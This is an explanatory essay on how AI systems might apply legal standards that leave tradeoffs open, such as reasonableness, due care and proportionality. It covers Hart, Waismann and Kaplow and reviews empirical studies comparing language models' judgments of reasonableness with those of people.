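# How AI systems should handle tradeoffs that the law leaves open

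## What does it mean for the law to leave a tradeoff open?

Many laws require people to act reasonably, to take due care, or to keep a harm in proportion to the aim it serves. These laws involve competing interests but don't fix how much each one counts. People have to weigh the interests themselves when they act, and a court may decide afterwards that they weighed them badly. AI systems now drive cars, carry out tasks on the internet and give legal advice, which brings them under the same laws or close to it. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how such systems should weigh these interests, and they disagree.

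Suppose a customer drops a bottle of cooking oil in a shop, and the law requires the shop to clean up the spill within a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable depends on how many people are walking past, whether the only clerk on duty is helping someone who has fainted, and whether a warning cone would be enough for a while. Each minute of delay spares the shop some trouble but exposes customers to some risk, and nobody has specified how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given amount of trouble. If the law instead set a limit of three minutes, the legislature would already have made that tradeoff, and the clerk would only have to meet the deadline.

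Lawyers call the three-minute law a rule, because its content is settled before anyone acts, and the reasonable-time law a standard, because its content is worked out case by case, through judgment. The difference is one of degree, since the rule has doubtful cases (does the clock start when the bottle breaks, or when somebody notices?) and the standard has clear ones (oil left at the entrance all afternoon). Doubt about how a law applies can come from open texture, vagueness or deliberate delegation, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish.

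### Open texture, vagueness and delegation

The Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture, or *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts), in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He was arguing against verificationism, the theory that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it. He objected that nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which an ordinary empirical word applies. Our definition of gold is good enough to tell it from other metals, but it wouldn't settle whether a metal was gold if it passed every known test and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Similarly, the word "mother" was usually clear until medicine allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child. Open texture in Waismann's sense is the possibility of vagueness, because a word that speakers now use with confidence may become unclear when a new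 kind of case arises.

H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, brought the idea into law. In a 1958 article, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* excerpts, he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. A car falls within the word's core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what he called the penumbra, where the word neither plainly applies nor plainly fails to apply. Three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart adopted Waismann's term and added an explanation that goes beyond language. Lawmakers, he argued, work under two handicaps. They don't know many of the facts that the future will bring, so their own aim is partly unformed. In banning vehicles they have chosen quiet over cars and buses. They have not thought about a child's electric toy car, so they have not decided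 whether to give up some of the quiet for the child's pleasure. Whoever has to rule on the toy car considers whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter, and then makes a choice. That choice settles what "vehicle" means in this rule and also fills in part of the lawmakers' aim.

Deciding whether an ordinary noun applies can therefore involve a tradeoff. A real example is the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott discusses in *Law and Language*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, because iron wheels damage roads whatever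 rides on them. Both courts knew English equally well. Endicott thinks they gave different weight to the principle of carrying out Parliament's purpose and the principle against convicting people of offences that Parliament had not clearly created. If neither principle had priority in existing law, then an acquittal and a conviction were both lawful. Lon Fuller, in his 1958 reply to Hart, went further and argued that purpose matters even where a word seems plainly to apply. His example was a working army truck that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial.

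Scholars dispute how much Hart's idea owes to Waismann's. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they described different phenomena, and that the English translation caused the confusion by dropping the words "of concepts". Others see a single range of cases, with Waismann's freak metals at one end and Hart's roller skates at the other. The dispute matters more to historians of philosophy than to people who have to act under a law, because Hart's two handicaps would trouble even a legislature that wrote in a perfectly precise language.

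Vagueness is a more familiar problem. A word is vague if its present use already has borderline cases. Philosophers illustrate this with the sorites paradox, which Endicott adapts to tyres: a new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so it seems that no tyre is ever bald. The same argument applies to "a reasonable time", since one more second never seems to turn a prompt clean-up into a late one. But lawmakers seldom rely on words like "bald". They either specify a tread depth or prohibit careless driving, which requires drivers to judge what they owe to other people. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that abstract terms of this sort are not vague at all. In his encyclopedia entry, Endicott disagrees, because no theory of careful driving will separate one tyre from another that is a molecule thinner. This seems right, though it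 makes vagueness a fairly small part of the difficulty. When a shop and an injured customer go to court, they are arguing about how far the clerk's other duties excuse the delay, not about one second.

Delegation differs from both because lawmakers intend it. They see the tradeoff and leave it to someone else. Hart described two ways of doing this. A legislature can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and then have an agency turn the phrase into detailed regulations before anyone faces a penalty. Or it can rely on common judgments of what is reasonable, in which case each person first tries to strike the balance and a court corrects the result. Civil lawyers call such broad provisions general clauses. Two doctrines in American constitutional law limit delegation. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts strike down statutes that are too unclear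 to follow. The nondelegation doctrine restricts how far Congress may give its legislative power away. *Vagueness and Nondelegation* (Ogale, 2022) connects the two, arguing that when Congress drafts a vague statute, it passes lawmaking authority to the courts and the executive. Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that as the nondelegation doctrine declined in the late twentieth century, the vagueness doctrine came to serve much of the same function.

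Vagueness is also confused with generality. A ban on animals in the shop is very general, because it covers both parrots and ponies, but it has few borderline cases. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that vagueness in the strict sense has no function in law, and that most arguments for its usefulness are really arguments for generality. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius argues against him.

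These distinctions matter to anyone who writes software to follow the law. A programmer can resolve vagueness by picking a number, but can't resolve open texture, because the troublesome case is one that nobody has thought of. Where lawmakers have delegated a decision, a programmer who picks a number exercises the delegated power, which raises the question of who was supposed to hold it. Code that treats "a reasonable time" as a vague way of writing "about three minutes" gets the law wrong, even if three minutes is usually fine.

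### Why lawmakers do it, and what it costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic account, distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule costs more to create, because somebody has to study the risk and choose the limit. A standard costs more to use, because each person has to predict what a court would decide, and each court has to work out an answer from scratch.

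How often the situation arises therefore matters. A rule costs more to draft than a standard but saves money each time somebody applies it, so on these costs alone, the rule is better when the total savings exceed the extra drafting cost. If a study of slippery floors costs $200,000 and a fixed limit saves $20 of thought and argument per spill, the rule pays for itself after 10,000 spills. For a hazard that turns up twice in a decade, the savings would never cover the cost of the study. Behaviour also matters, because people who can easily look up a rule are more likely to follow it than to guess correctly what a court will later say.

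Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. The usual complaint against rules is that they catch conduct they should spare and miss conduct they should catch. Part of that complaint is really about simple rules. A legislature could enact a table of clean-up times by liquid, floor surface and hour of the day, and the table would still be a rule. (Some scholars now expect AI to make tables of this kind so cheap that standards lose their point.)

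The law also leaves tradeoffs open because lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and easier drafting would not entirely remove this problem. Hart's example was the old advice to stop, look and listen where one expects traffic. Following it takes almost no effort and does no harm, except when the driver is rushing a bleeding man to hospital. Lawmakers cannot foresee which interests a precaution will sacrifice, so they cannot decide beforehand how much sacrifice to accept. Hart contrasted this with killing, where a rule with a short list of exceptions works because very few circumstances change anyone's view of how bad a killing is. His contrast suggests a rough test, which is that a rule will do when one easily recognised feature outweighs nearly everything that might come with it. Spills fail the test because much depends on what else is going on in the shop.

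Lawmakers also use vague terms for political reasons. Legislators who can't agree on a number of minutes can often agree on the word "reasonable" and leave the courts to settle the rest. Courts use vague terms too. When the US Supreme Court returned to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1955 to say how fast states had to desegregate their schools, it wrote "with all deliberate speed". According to Lanius, the Court presumably chose the phrase for its vagueness. Many school districts then used it as an excuse for years of delay, so the example shows a danger of vague wording as well as a reason for it.

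In "The Value of Vagueness", Endicott defends vague law. He grants that precision guides people and makes disputes easier to resolve, but he points out that it can be arbitrary too. Under a three-minute limit, a clerk who spent four minutes reviving a customer would be at fault, while one who watched the oil spread for two minutes and fifty seconds would not. For some subjects, no precise formulation is available. A vague standard can also leave a decision to people who are better equipped to make it, and it can prompt private parties to work out sensible arrangements among themselves. The argument from delegation holds only if the courts or officials who receive the power are competent to use it, a condition that also matters when the power might go to an AI system.

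Leaving a tradeoff open mainly burdens the people who have to obey the law. Hart acknowledged that a person under a standard of care may learn what it required only after the event, from a court. Endicott describes the resulting objection that if the law did not settle the matter at the time, a judge who imposes liability is imposing it retroactively. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia treats as a fundamental statement of the modern American position, the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on noise that disrupts schools, but gave three reasons for striking down vaguer laws. People of ordinary intelligence need a fair chance to know what the law prohibits. Police, judges and juries need explicit standards, or they will apply the law arbitrarily and discriminate. And people who cannot tell what is prohibited will give up lawful speech to be safe.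 Shops face a milder version of each problem. Two juries may disagree about whether the same four-minute delay was reasonable, and a nervous manager may close a whole aisle because of one dropped grape.

### Reasonableness, due care and proportionality

Reasonableness is the broadest of the open standards. Statutes and contracts use it for times, prices, notice and force, and it requires conduct that a sensible person could defend in the circumstances. Its best-known application is due care, or reasonable care, in negligence law, under which people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Hart described due care as a balance between taking precautions that avert substantial harm and not sacrificing too much of other respectable interests. Judges and economists have tried to turn this balance into a formula, but the standard itself doesn't include one.

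Prussian administrative courts developed proportionality in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later brought it into constitutional law, and it spread widely from there. In European Union law, the proportionality test usually has four stages. Suppose a city runs a covered market and installs cameras to catch spills early.

1. *Legitimate aim.* The measure must serve a purpose that the authority may pursue. Preventing falls is one.
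2. *Suitability.* The measure must be capable of achieving the purpose. If nobody watches the screens, the cameras fail here.
3. *Necessity.* No less burdensome measure may achieve the purpose equally well. Cameras that film only the floor might do the job without recording faces.
4. *Balancing.* The burden that remains must be reasonable in view of the competing interests. Here somebody has to set the privacy of shoppers against a number of broken hips.

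The early stages depend largely on evidence about what works. Most of the open tradeoff is in the balancing stage, though the stages are less distinct in practice than in theory. The European Court of Justice, for example, often merges necessity with balancing. Other areas of law use the word "proportionality" for a different test. A person acting in self-defence must not answer a minor threat with deadly force. In armed conflict, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A commander therefore has to compare lives with military advantage, and the treaty gives no common unit for the comparison.

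### Where an AI system comes in

An AI system can encounter an open legal standard in three roles, each with different demands. In the first, the AI has to comply. A cleaning robot in the shop must decide whether to finish mopping aisle two or go at once to the oil in aisle five. The legal duty falls on the shop, not the robot, but whether the shop meets it depends on what the robot does. The robot has to act before any court has ruled and with only the information from its sensors, but it can act cautiously, for instance by blocking the aisle.

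The AI can also act as an adviser, as when a manager asks an assistant on a phone how quickly staff must deal with spills. The assistant can give a range, explain what would change the answer, or say that the law is unsettled. The manager is free to ignore the answer, but the assistant's influence may still be large. If ten thousand managers receive the same answer, the legal standard begins to work like a rule that no legislature enacted.

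Finally, an AI may judge others, as when a court or an insurer uses a system to assess whether the shop was too slow. This role leaves the least room to avoid a decision. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge may not decline to decide because the law is unclear or has a gap. They list general clauses such as "reasonableness" among the main difficulties for AI in the courtroom, along with conflicting provisions and the burden of proof. They conclude that the available remedies, such as systems that look up legal sources before answering or that combine language models with formal logic, help with narrow problems but fall short where a decision calls for discretion and for reasons that the parties can examine. They based this conclusion on an analysis of what judging requires and did not test any systems, so it is better evidence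 of where the difficulty lies than of how well a current model would perform. The demand for reasons is also greater for a judge than for a cleaning robot, because a losing party can appeal against a judgment only if somebody can state the grounds for it.

In each role, the system's designers need a way to fill the gap that lawmakers left, and the proposals rely on three strategies. Under copying, the AI reproduces the judgment that people or courts would make, so the robot goes to the oil when most shopkeepers, or most judges, would think it should. Under commensuration, the AI measures the competing considerations on one scale, such as money or expected injuries, and calculates which course comes out best. Under deference, the AI leaves the decision to a person or institution with the authority to make it, such as the manager, a regulator or a court.

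## What would an AI copy if it copied human judgment?

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot want it to deal with spills as people would. They could record how long shops usually take to clean up a spill and program the average. They could ask the public how long is reasonable, or work out from past verdicts how much delay juries and judges have excused. Or they could program the reasons that courts give for their decisions. These methods may give different results. Shops might take twelve minutes on average, while most shoppers think that anything over eight is too slow and juries tend to blame shops that took six. A judge explaining a decision might discuss the cost of a second clerk and mention none of these figures.

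*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) also uses a spill in a grocery store to distinguish how long stores take to clean up from how long they should take. Lawyers have long disagreed about which of the two "reasonable" refers to, so designers who copy either one are taking a side in that disagreement.

### Usual conduct and proper conduct

On the descriptive reading, conduct is reasonable if it is common. Scholars often trace this view to Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1881 that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct". Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, thinks they misread him, since Holmes meant the habits of prudent people, not everybody's. On the normative reading, reasonable conduct is what people ought to do, whether the measure is welfare, virtue or respect for other people's freedom.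 The legal theorist Peter Westen defends this view by arguing that average people have often behaved badly and are still accountable for it. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in a 2004 dissent about the police questioning of a seventeen-year-old. He saw no reason for a court to treat the boy as the statistically average person, who would be a married, working white woman of 35 with a high school degree. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, argue that only normative definitions are logically acceptable, though they don't endorse a particular one.

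The best-known case on the subject is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers, which would have brought them weather warnings (Hand 1932). The tugs' owner could reply that only one company in the trade supplied radios, while the others relied on whatever sets their crews brought along. Hand, writing for the appeals court, accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but added that "strictly it is never its measure" (excerpted in Whitney). He reasoned that an adequate set cost little and plainly protected the barges, and that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device.

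Later courts have followed the Second Circuit. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court held that eye doctors could be negligent for not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, even though the profession's standard practice did not require the test. An AI system can therefore treat data on what people usually do as evidence of due care, but not as the definition of it.

Programmers may still be tempted to define reasonable conduct as average conduct. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, warns that a vague standard attracts competing interpretations, and that people who want to automate the law will favour whichever is easiest to code. Average conduct is one of the easiest, since the defendant is liable for not taking a precaution that most people take. The data may already exist for driving, because cars and mapping services record speed, braking and weather in great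 detail, but they don't exist for many other activities. Nobody knows, for example, how often the average Tilt-A-Whirl operator checks on the riders. A court could refuse to find fault where the data are too sparse to give a reliable average, but careless people would then escape liability because what they did was unusual.

Copying average conduct also fits the law poorly. Francis Bohlen, who drafted the first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, denied in 1926 that the reasonable man is the average man. No state's model jury instructions tell jurors to look for average conduct. Sheppard also distinguishes average conduct from the conduct of an average person. The average person has never operated a crane and would do it badly, but most people who operate cranes for a living do it well. A robot that copies "the average" could therefore learn the habits of professional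 cleaners or those of a teenager on a first shift, depending on whom its designers measured.

The normative reading still leaves room for copying. Tobia separates two questions, whether reasonableness is about what is common or what is good, and whose standards count. A normative theory can still take its values from the community, in which case an AI could copy what people approve of and ignore what they do. If the right values don't depend on anyone's opinion, human judgments are only evidence of what is reasonable, just as a doctor's opinion is evidence of an illness. Copying them would then be justified only as far as people tend to get the answer right.

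### What lay people call reasonable

A third reading holds that reasonableness is partly descriptive and partly normative. The torts scholar Benjamin Zipursky had suggested something like this, and Tobia tested whether ordinary people think this way. In his main experiment he recruited 217 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about thirteen quantities that can matter in a lawsuit. These included the number of days someone takes to accept a contract with no deadline, the interest rate on a loan, and the number of loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal amount and another the reasonable amount. A fourth group read a short account of what jurors do, then estimated the legally reasonable amount.

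For eleven of the thirteen quantities, the mean "reasonable" answer fell between the mean estimate of the average and the mean ideal. By chance alone, this would happen for about four. The mean "legally reasonable" answer also fell between them for eleven quantities. For example, participants thought that defendants wait seventeen weeks on average for a criminal trial and should ideally wait seven, and they considered ten weeks legally reasonable. Two smaller experiments on twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, showed much the same pattern.

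An AI that copied average conduct would therefore tolerate a seventeen-week delay that people regard as unreasonable, and one that insisted on the ideal would reject a ten-week delay that they accept. But the experiment does not provide a formula for combining the average and the ideal. The ideal had more influence than the average, and in the group without the legal introduction, the ideal alone predicted the answers almost as well as both together. Tobia also chose quantities for which he expected the average and the ideal to differ. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so the compromise appears in the group means, and nobody knows how many individuals would have made it. The averages were also people's guesses. If the actual average delay were thirty weeks, an AI that combined that figure with the ideal would treat a delay well above ten weeks as reasonable.

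Tobia argues that courts should apply the standard in this mixed way too, citing its history, the ordinary meaning of the word, and the absurd results that a purely descriptive or purely normative test produces in some areas of law. His move from how people judge to how courts should judge assumes that legal terms ought to carry their ordinary meaning, which Miller and Perry's side of the debate has little reason to accept for this term. The psychological claim is better supported. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) reviews later studies and concludes that they support an intermediate standard and count against the idea that lay people weigh costs and benefits or apply a demanding moral test.

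### How mock jurors decide

Naming a reasonable number of weeks is different from holding someone liable. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) had people decide negligence cases as if they were jurors, using a real jury instruction from Delaware. In one case, a man is burned in a collision with a chemical truck, and reinforced sides on the truck would have prevented the injury. Jaeger told some participants that 90% of companies in the defendant's position would have bought reinforced trucks, and told others 10%. The reinforced trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000, and Jaeger varied whether they cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000. An economist would call the company negligent at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

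The 99 participants in the first experiment paid attention to what other companies would have done. They found negligence 77% of the time when 90% of companies would have taken the precaution, and 49% of the time when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference. Cost still had no effect in a second experiment with 111 people, where Jaeger widened the gap between cost and expected harm so that the precaution cost either a ninth as much as the harm or nine times as much.

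These results only partly match Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*. Hand said that common practice does not set the standard of care, and pointed to how cheap a radio was. The mock jurors gave common practice a great deal of weight, but Jaeger detected no effect of how cheap the precaution was. Still, they didn't treat custom as a full defence, since about half of them blamed a defendant who had done what 90% of others would do. Even when the conduct was both customary and justified on cost, 42% found negligence. Jaeger suggests that some participants may have wanted whoever caused the injury to pay for it.

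In two more experiments, Jaeger tested whether verdicts of negligence jump once more than half of others would have taken the precaution, as they should if people equate "reasonable" with "what most people do". Jaeger varied that share from 0% to 90% and found no clear jump. Blame rose more or less steadily as the share increased. This makes lay judgment harder to code than Sheppard's majority rule, because there is no obvious point at which conduct becomes unreasonable.

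The participants decided alone and online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and real jurors seldom learn exactly what percentage of other people would have acted differently. The experiments therefore show which facts people consider relevant, but they are weaker evidence of what an actual jury would do. Sheppard adds that the experiments can't distinguish people who care about average conduct from people who care about a convention that happens to be common.

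The answer may also depend on who is asked. Patel and colleagues cite scholars who suggest that men and women may differ over whether a mistake about consent to sexual touching was reasonable, and that Black and white people may differ over whether a police stop was reasonable. A designer who averages everyone's answers gives most weight to the largest group in the sample. That might do little harm for a question about a spill, but for a police stop it could give the people officers stop most often the least say in what counts as reasonable.

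### Do judges follow rules of their own?

Judges regularly apply open standards, and court records contain many of their decisions that an AI could learn from. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. A magistrate could release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or set a secured bond, which requires one. To impose a secured bond in a misdemeanour case, the magistrate must find clear and convincing evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public. This is an open standard because it specifies the relevant dangers but not how to weigh the evidence for them.

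The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a chain of at most five simple questions about matters such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions. They conclude that these judges generally behave like algorithms.

That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. Simple rules naturally fit better once the cases they get wrong are gone. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate was right in about 60% to 99% of cases, with a median of 78%. The researchers justify the removal by citing problems with the data. They read the paperwork for 100 of the unpredictable cases, and every one had a mistake on a form, a charge from another county that the database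 lacked, or a detail that the database did not record.

The unrecorded details include the kind of fact that a standard allows a judge to consider. In one pair of cases, the database listed the same offence, an assault on a family member. The magistrate granted a personal bond in the first case and refused it in the second because the second assault was more violent. A program trained on the database would have treated the two defendants alike. The study is good evidence that magistrates handle much of their routine work by something like rules, and that they sometimes depart from those rules for reasons a copy would miss.

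The magistrates also followed different rules from one another. Two similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss, when different magistrates decided them. Unrecorded differences between the cases must explain some of the mismatches, but they affect both figures, so the gap between the figures probably reflects differences between the magistrates. For one pair of magistrates, the trees gave different results in 94% of the cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Whether a defendant was African American was among the fifteen most useful predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates, which may or may not mean that those magistrates took race into account.

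An AI trained on judicial opinions would learn to justify decisions as courts do, but it might still be a poor guide to what courts decide. The magistrates' forms state the "clear and convincing evidence" standard, while the trees predict the outcome from age and old warrants. The written reasons may still be sincere, because a tree can predict a decision without containing the reason for it. Negligence law has a similar gap between the official standard and how people judge. Under the current *Restatement*, courts should consider how likely and how serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent, yet Jaeger's mock jurors were not swayed by whether the precaution was worth its cost. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) cites an experiment in which people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the idea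 of a reasonably prudent person.

### For and against copying

The first argument for copying human judgment is that it gives people fair notice, which standards usually do poorly. Customers can anticipate how a robot will act if it behaves like a careful clerk, and the shop has a fair chance of meeting the expectations they already hold. If a jury is going to judge the shop, copying is also a prudent way to predict what the jury will think.

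Another argument for copying human judgment is democratic. In American negligence cases, the jury decides whether conduct was reasonable whenever reasonable people could disagree. A designer who programs an AI with their own theory of safety takes over some of the community's power to decide. Copying the community's judgment appears to avoid this.

Sheppard's main worry about automation is that jurors take part in government by deliberating together, and a machine that replaced them would end this even if it reached the same verdicts. That seems right for an AI that judges, but it is a much weaker objection to a cleaning robot. If the robot waits too long and somebody falls, a jury can still decide whether the shop was at fault.

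Human judgments vary, which is a problem for an AI that predicts them. If 49% of people would find negligence, an AI that copies the majority will report that the conduct was reasonable, without showing how close the vote was. In Harris County, a model of the average magistrate would be a poor guide to how the one hearing the case will decide. An adviser can report the spread of opinion. A robot can aim to satisfy nine people in ten instead of a bare majority, but Jaeger's results suggest that this could be very expensive, because many people find fault with conduct that is both normal and justified on cost.

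Averaging many judgments cancels out individual quirks, but it leaves any bias that most people share. Arbel, who thinks language models can estimate lay judgments cheaply, replies that judges already rely on their own intuitions when they apply the reasonable person standard, and that jury selection is skewed. He argues that with a visible record of what ordinary people think, judges would at least have to justify departing from it. Manchanda and colleagues similarly argue that a simple written rule is easier to inspect and correct than a judge. Both replies are persuasive, but they defend human judgment only as a starting point. Anyone who removes race from a model of bail decisions because race shouldn't count is relying on a principle that did not come from those decisions. A designer who wants to correct for bias therefore needs a source of principles other than the judgments being copied.

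Careless custom, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, raises the same difficulty. Copying what people call reasonable instead of what they do helps, since Tobia's participants set the reasonable amount closer to the ideal than usual practice was. But lay standards still move with practice, and widespread use of AI could make that worse. If most shops buy robots that match the usual clean-up time, the robots' own times will soon be the usual ones. A system that only copies will never be the first to put a radio on a tug, so a slow habit could persist for years, with every shop able to point to the others.

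Machines also have different abilities from the people they would copy, and human judgments of care allow for human limits. In Jaeger's last experiment, the defendants were individuals who had failed to see, hear or remember something, or had reacted too slowly, and participants blamed them less when most people would have made the same mistake. The fact that most clerks would have overlooked the oil doesn't excuse a robot with cameras on every side. But the robot may not be able to tell a customer who has fainted from one kneeling to read a label, which any clerk could do.

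A defender of copying can answer that the robot should copy people's judgments about what a robot ought to do. Those judgments are much less settled than judgments about what a person ought to do, because people have had little experience of robots, and answers collected today may not last. Courts do have some experience deciding how new technology changes what people ought to do. Once a cheap and reliable radio existed, Hand expected tug owners to use it, and how tugs had managed without one no longer determined how careful owners had to be.

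## How closely do language models match human judgments of reasonableness?

Designers who want an AI to copy human judgment could start with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models are trained to predict text using enormous amounts of human writing, much of which consists of people blaming, excusing or suing one another. The models may therefore have learned what people consider reasonable without anyone conducting a survey. Some judges are also interested in language models. Patel and colleagues quote Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, who at first found it "positively ludicrous" that the models might help to interpret legal texts. By 2024, his view was "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

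Several researchers have put the same questions to models and to people. How well their answers match depends on the question and on whether the people are members of the public, law students or judges.

### Estimating reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues took the thirteen quantities from Tobia's experiment, in which people's "reasonable" amounts mostly fell between the average and the ideal, and added twelve more. The new ones include the length of a traffic stop, the price of a permit for a demonstration and the number of hours a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a paid-survey website. About half gave the amount they considered legally reasonable. The rest gave the ideal amount, so that the researchers could see whether models that differed from people leaned towards the ideal. Twenty-six models from six companies answered only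 the question about reasonable amounts, twenty times for each quantity.

None of these questions has a correct answer, so the researchers used three statistical tests to compare the whole range of people's answers with that of the models.

- *Spread.* The Brown–Forsythe test compares how far each group's answers lie from that group's own median. It detects whether people disagree among themselves more than the models do.
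- *Distribution.* The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes each possible amount in turn and compares the share of human answers at or below it with the share of model answers at or below it. The result is the largest gap.
- *Direction.* The Brunner–Munzel test estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one. If neither group tends to answer higher, the figure is 50%.

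The spread differed on 20 of the 25 questions, the distribution on 23 and the direction on 19. Sixteen questions showed all three differences. The two that showed none were about how late a building project may finish and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before somebody should report them.

These counts exaggerate how much the models differ from people. With about 500 model answers and 230 human answers per question, the tests can detect small differences. Each model also supplied up to twenty of the answers, so the answers are not independent and the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. Large gaps were rarer. One group gave the higher answer in at least 80% of random pairings of a model answer with a human answer on only four questions. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well, and that the models' median was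 not "wildly divergent" from the human one on any question.

Some of the medians make that conclusion look generous:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
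| Share of a car maker's profits spent on safety | 15% | 5% |

The models' answers on detention differed from the public's, allowing nine times as much, and a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen person's 94% of the time. Patel and colleagues note that the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies. They consider this finding tentative because they did not choose the questions to detect such a bias, and several of the other questions point in no clear direction.

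The models may also have been recalling actual rules. Federal law generally gives the US government 90 days to remove an immigrant after a final removal order, and several states set 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the landlord question. If this explanation is right, the models gave the legal rule while the people surveyed said what seemed fair to them, which makes the models' answer poor evidence of what a jury would think.

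The models' answers to the landlord question were also quite uniform. For a demonstration permit, most model answers were exactly $50, while the typical human answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. But on immigrant detention, the models disagreed with one another much more than people did. The typical model answer was 60 days from the models' median, while the typical human answer was 8 days from the human median.

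Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with a degree than to those of other participants. The differences were small. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models averaged 0.702 with white participants and 0.686 with the others. The groups of people differed clearly from one another on only three questions. None of the questions concerned a mistaken belief about sexual consent, a subject on which scholars expect men and women to disagree, so the study can't show whether a model's answers would be closer to men's or women's there.

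The researchers told the models to give a number without any reasoning. The human participants also answered quickly, averaging six minutes and 41 seconds for the whole survey, or about sixteen seconds a question, so the study compares first impressions from both. But the questions left out the circumstances that an open standard depends on. The models had to say how long a traffic stop should take without knowing whether the driver was drunk or had a broken tail light. A model could match people perfectly on such questions and still misjudge how much longer a shop may take to deal with a spill when its only clerk is helping a customer who has fainted.

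### Judging negligence, consent and hidden fees

Arbel tested whether models respond to changes in circumstances as people do. His motivating case is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), in which a man tried to claim a fighter jet advertised on television in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim, ruling that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement for a real offer. She had no evidence of how it looked to the teenagers it was aimed at. Arbel proposes using language models to check such intuitions cheaply.

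Asking a model directly what a reasonable person would think is a poor test, because the model may repeat a legal textbook or guess which answer the questioner wants. Arbel therefore treated each session with a model as a separate participant in an experiment. Sessions share no memory, so the model cannot adjust its answer about one version of a story to fit its answer about another. He then looked at how the answers changed between versions. If people blame a defendant more when a precaution is common, Arbel counts a model as matching them when its blame ratings also rise, even if it uses the rating scale differently.

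Arbel repeated three published experiments on people, using language models in place of the human participants, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He used eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only seven in the negligence study. In about half the sessions he gave the model a character to play, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leaned Democrat and had a high school education, a comfortable income and an IQ of 102. The model ratings given here come from those sessions.

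The first was Jaeger's negligence experiment, in which mock jurors responded to how many others would have taken a precaution but did not clearly respond to whether the precaution was worth its cost. Arbel used a 21-point scale that combines the verdict with the participant's confidence in it.

| Rise in blame when the precaution was | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Common instead of rare | 4.98 points | 9.71 points |
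| Worth its cost instead of too expensive | 1.1 points (not significant) | 4.41 points |

The models therefore put social conformity above cost-benefit analysis, as people do. Individually, six of the seven did so, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel finds this striking because legal textbooks teach the opposite order, so a model that had only memorised them would have put cost-benefit analysis first. He infers that the models learned from how people talk about carelessness.

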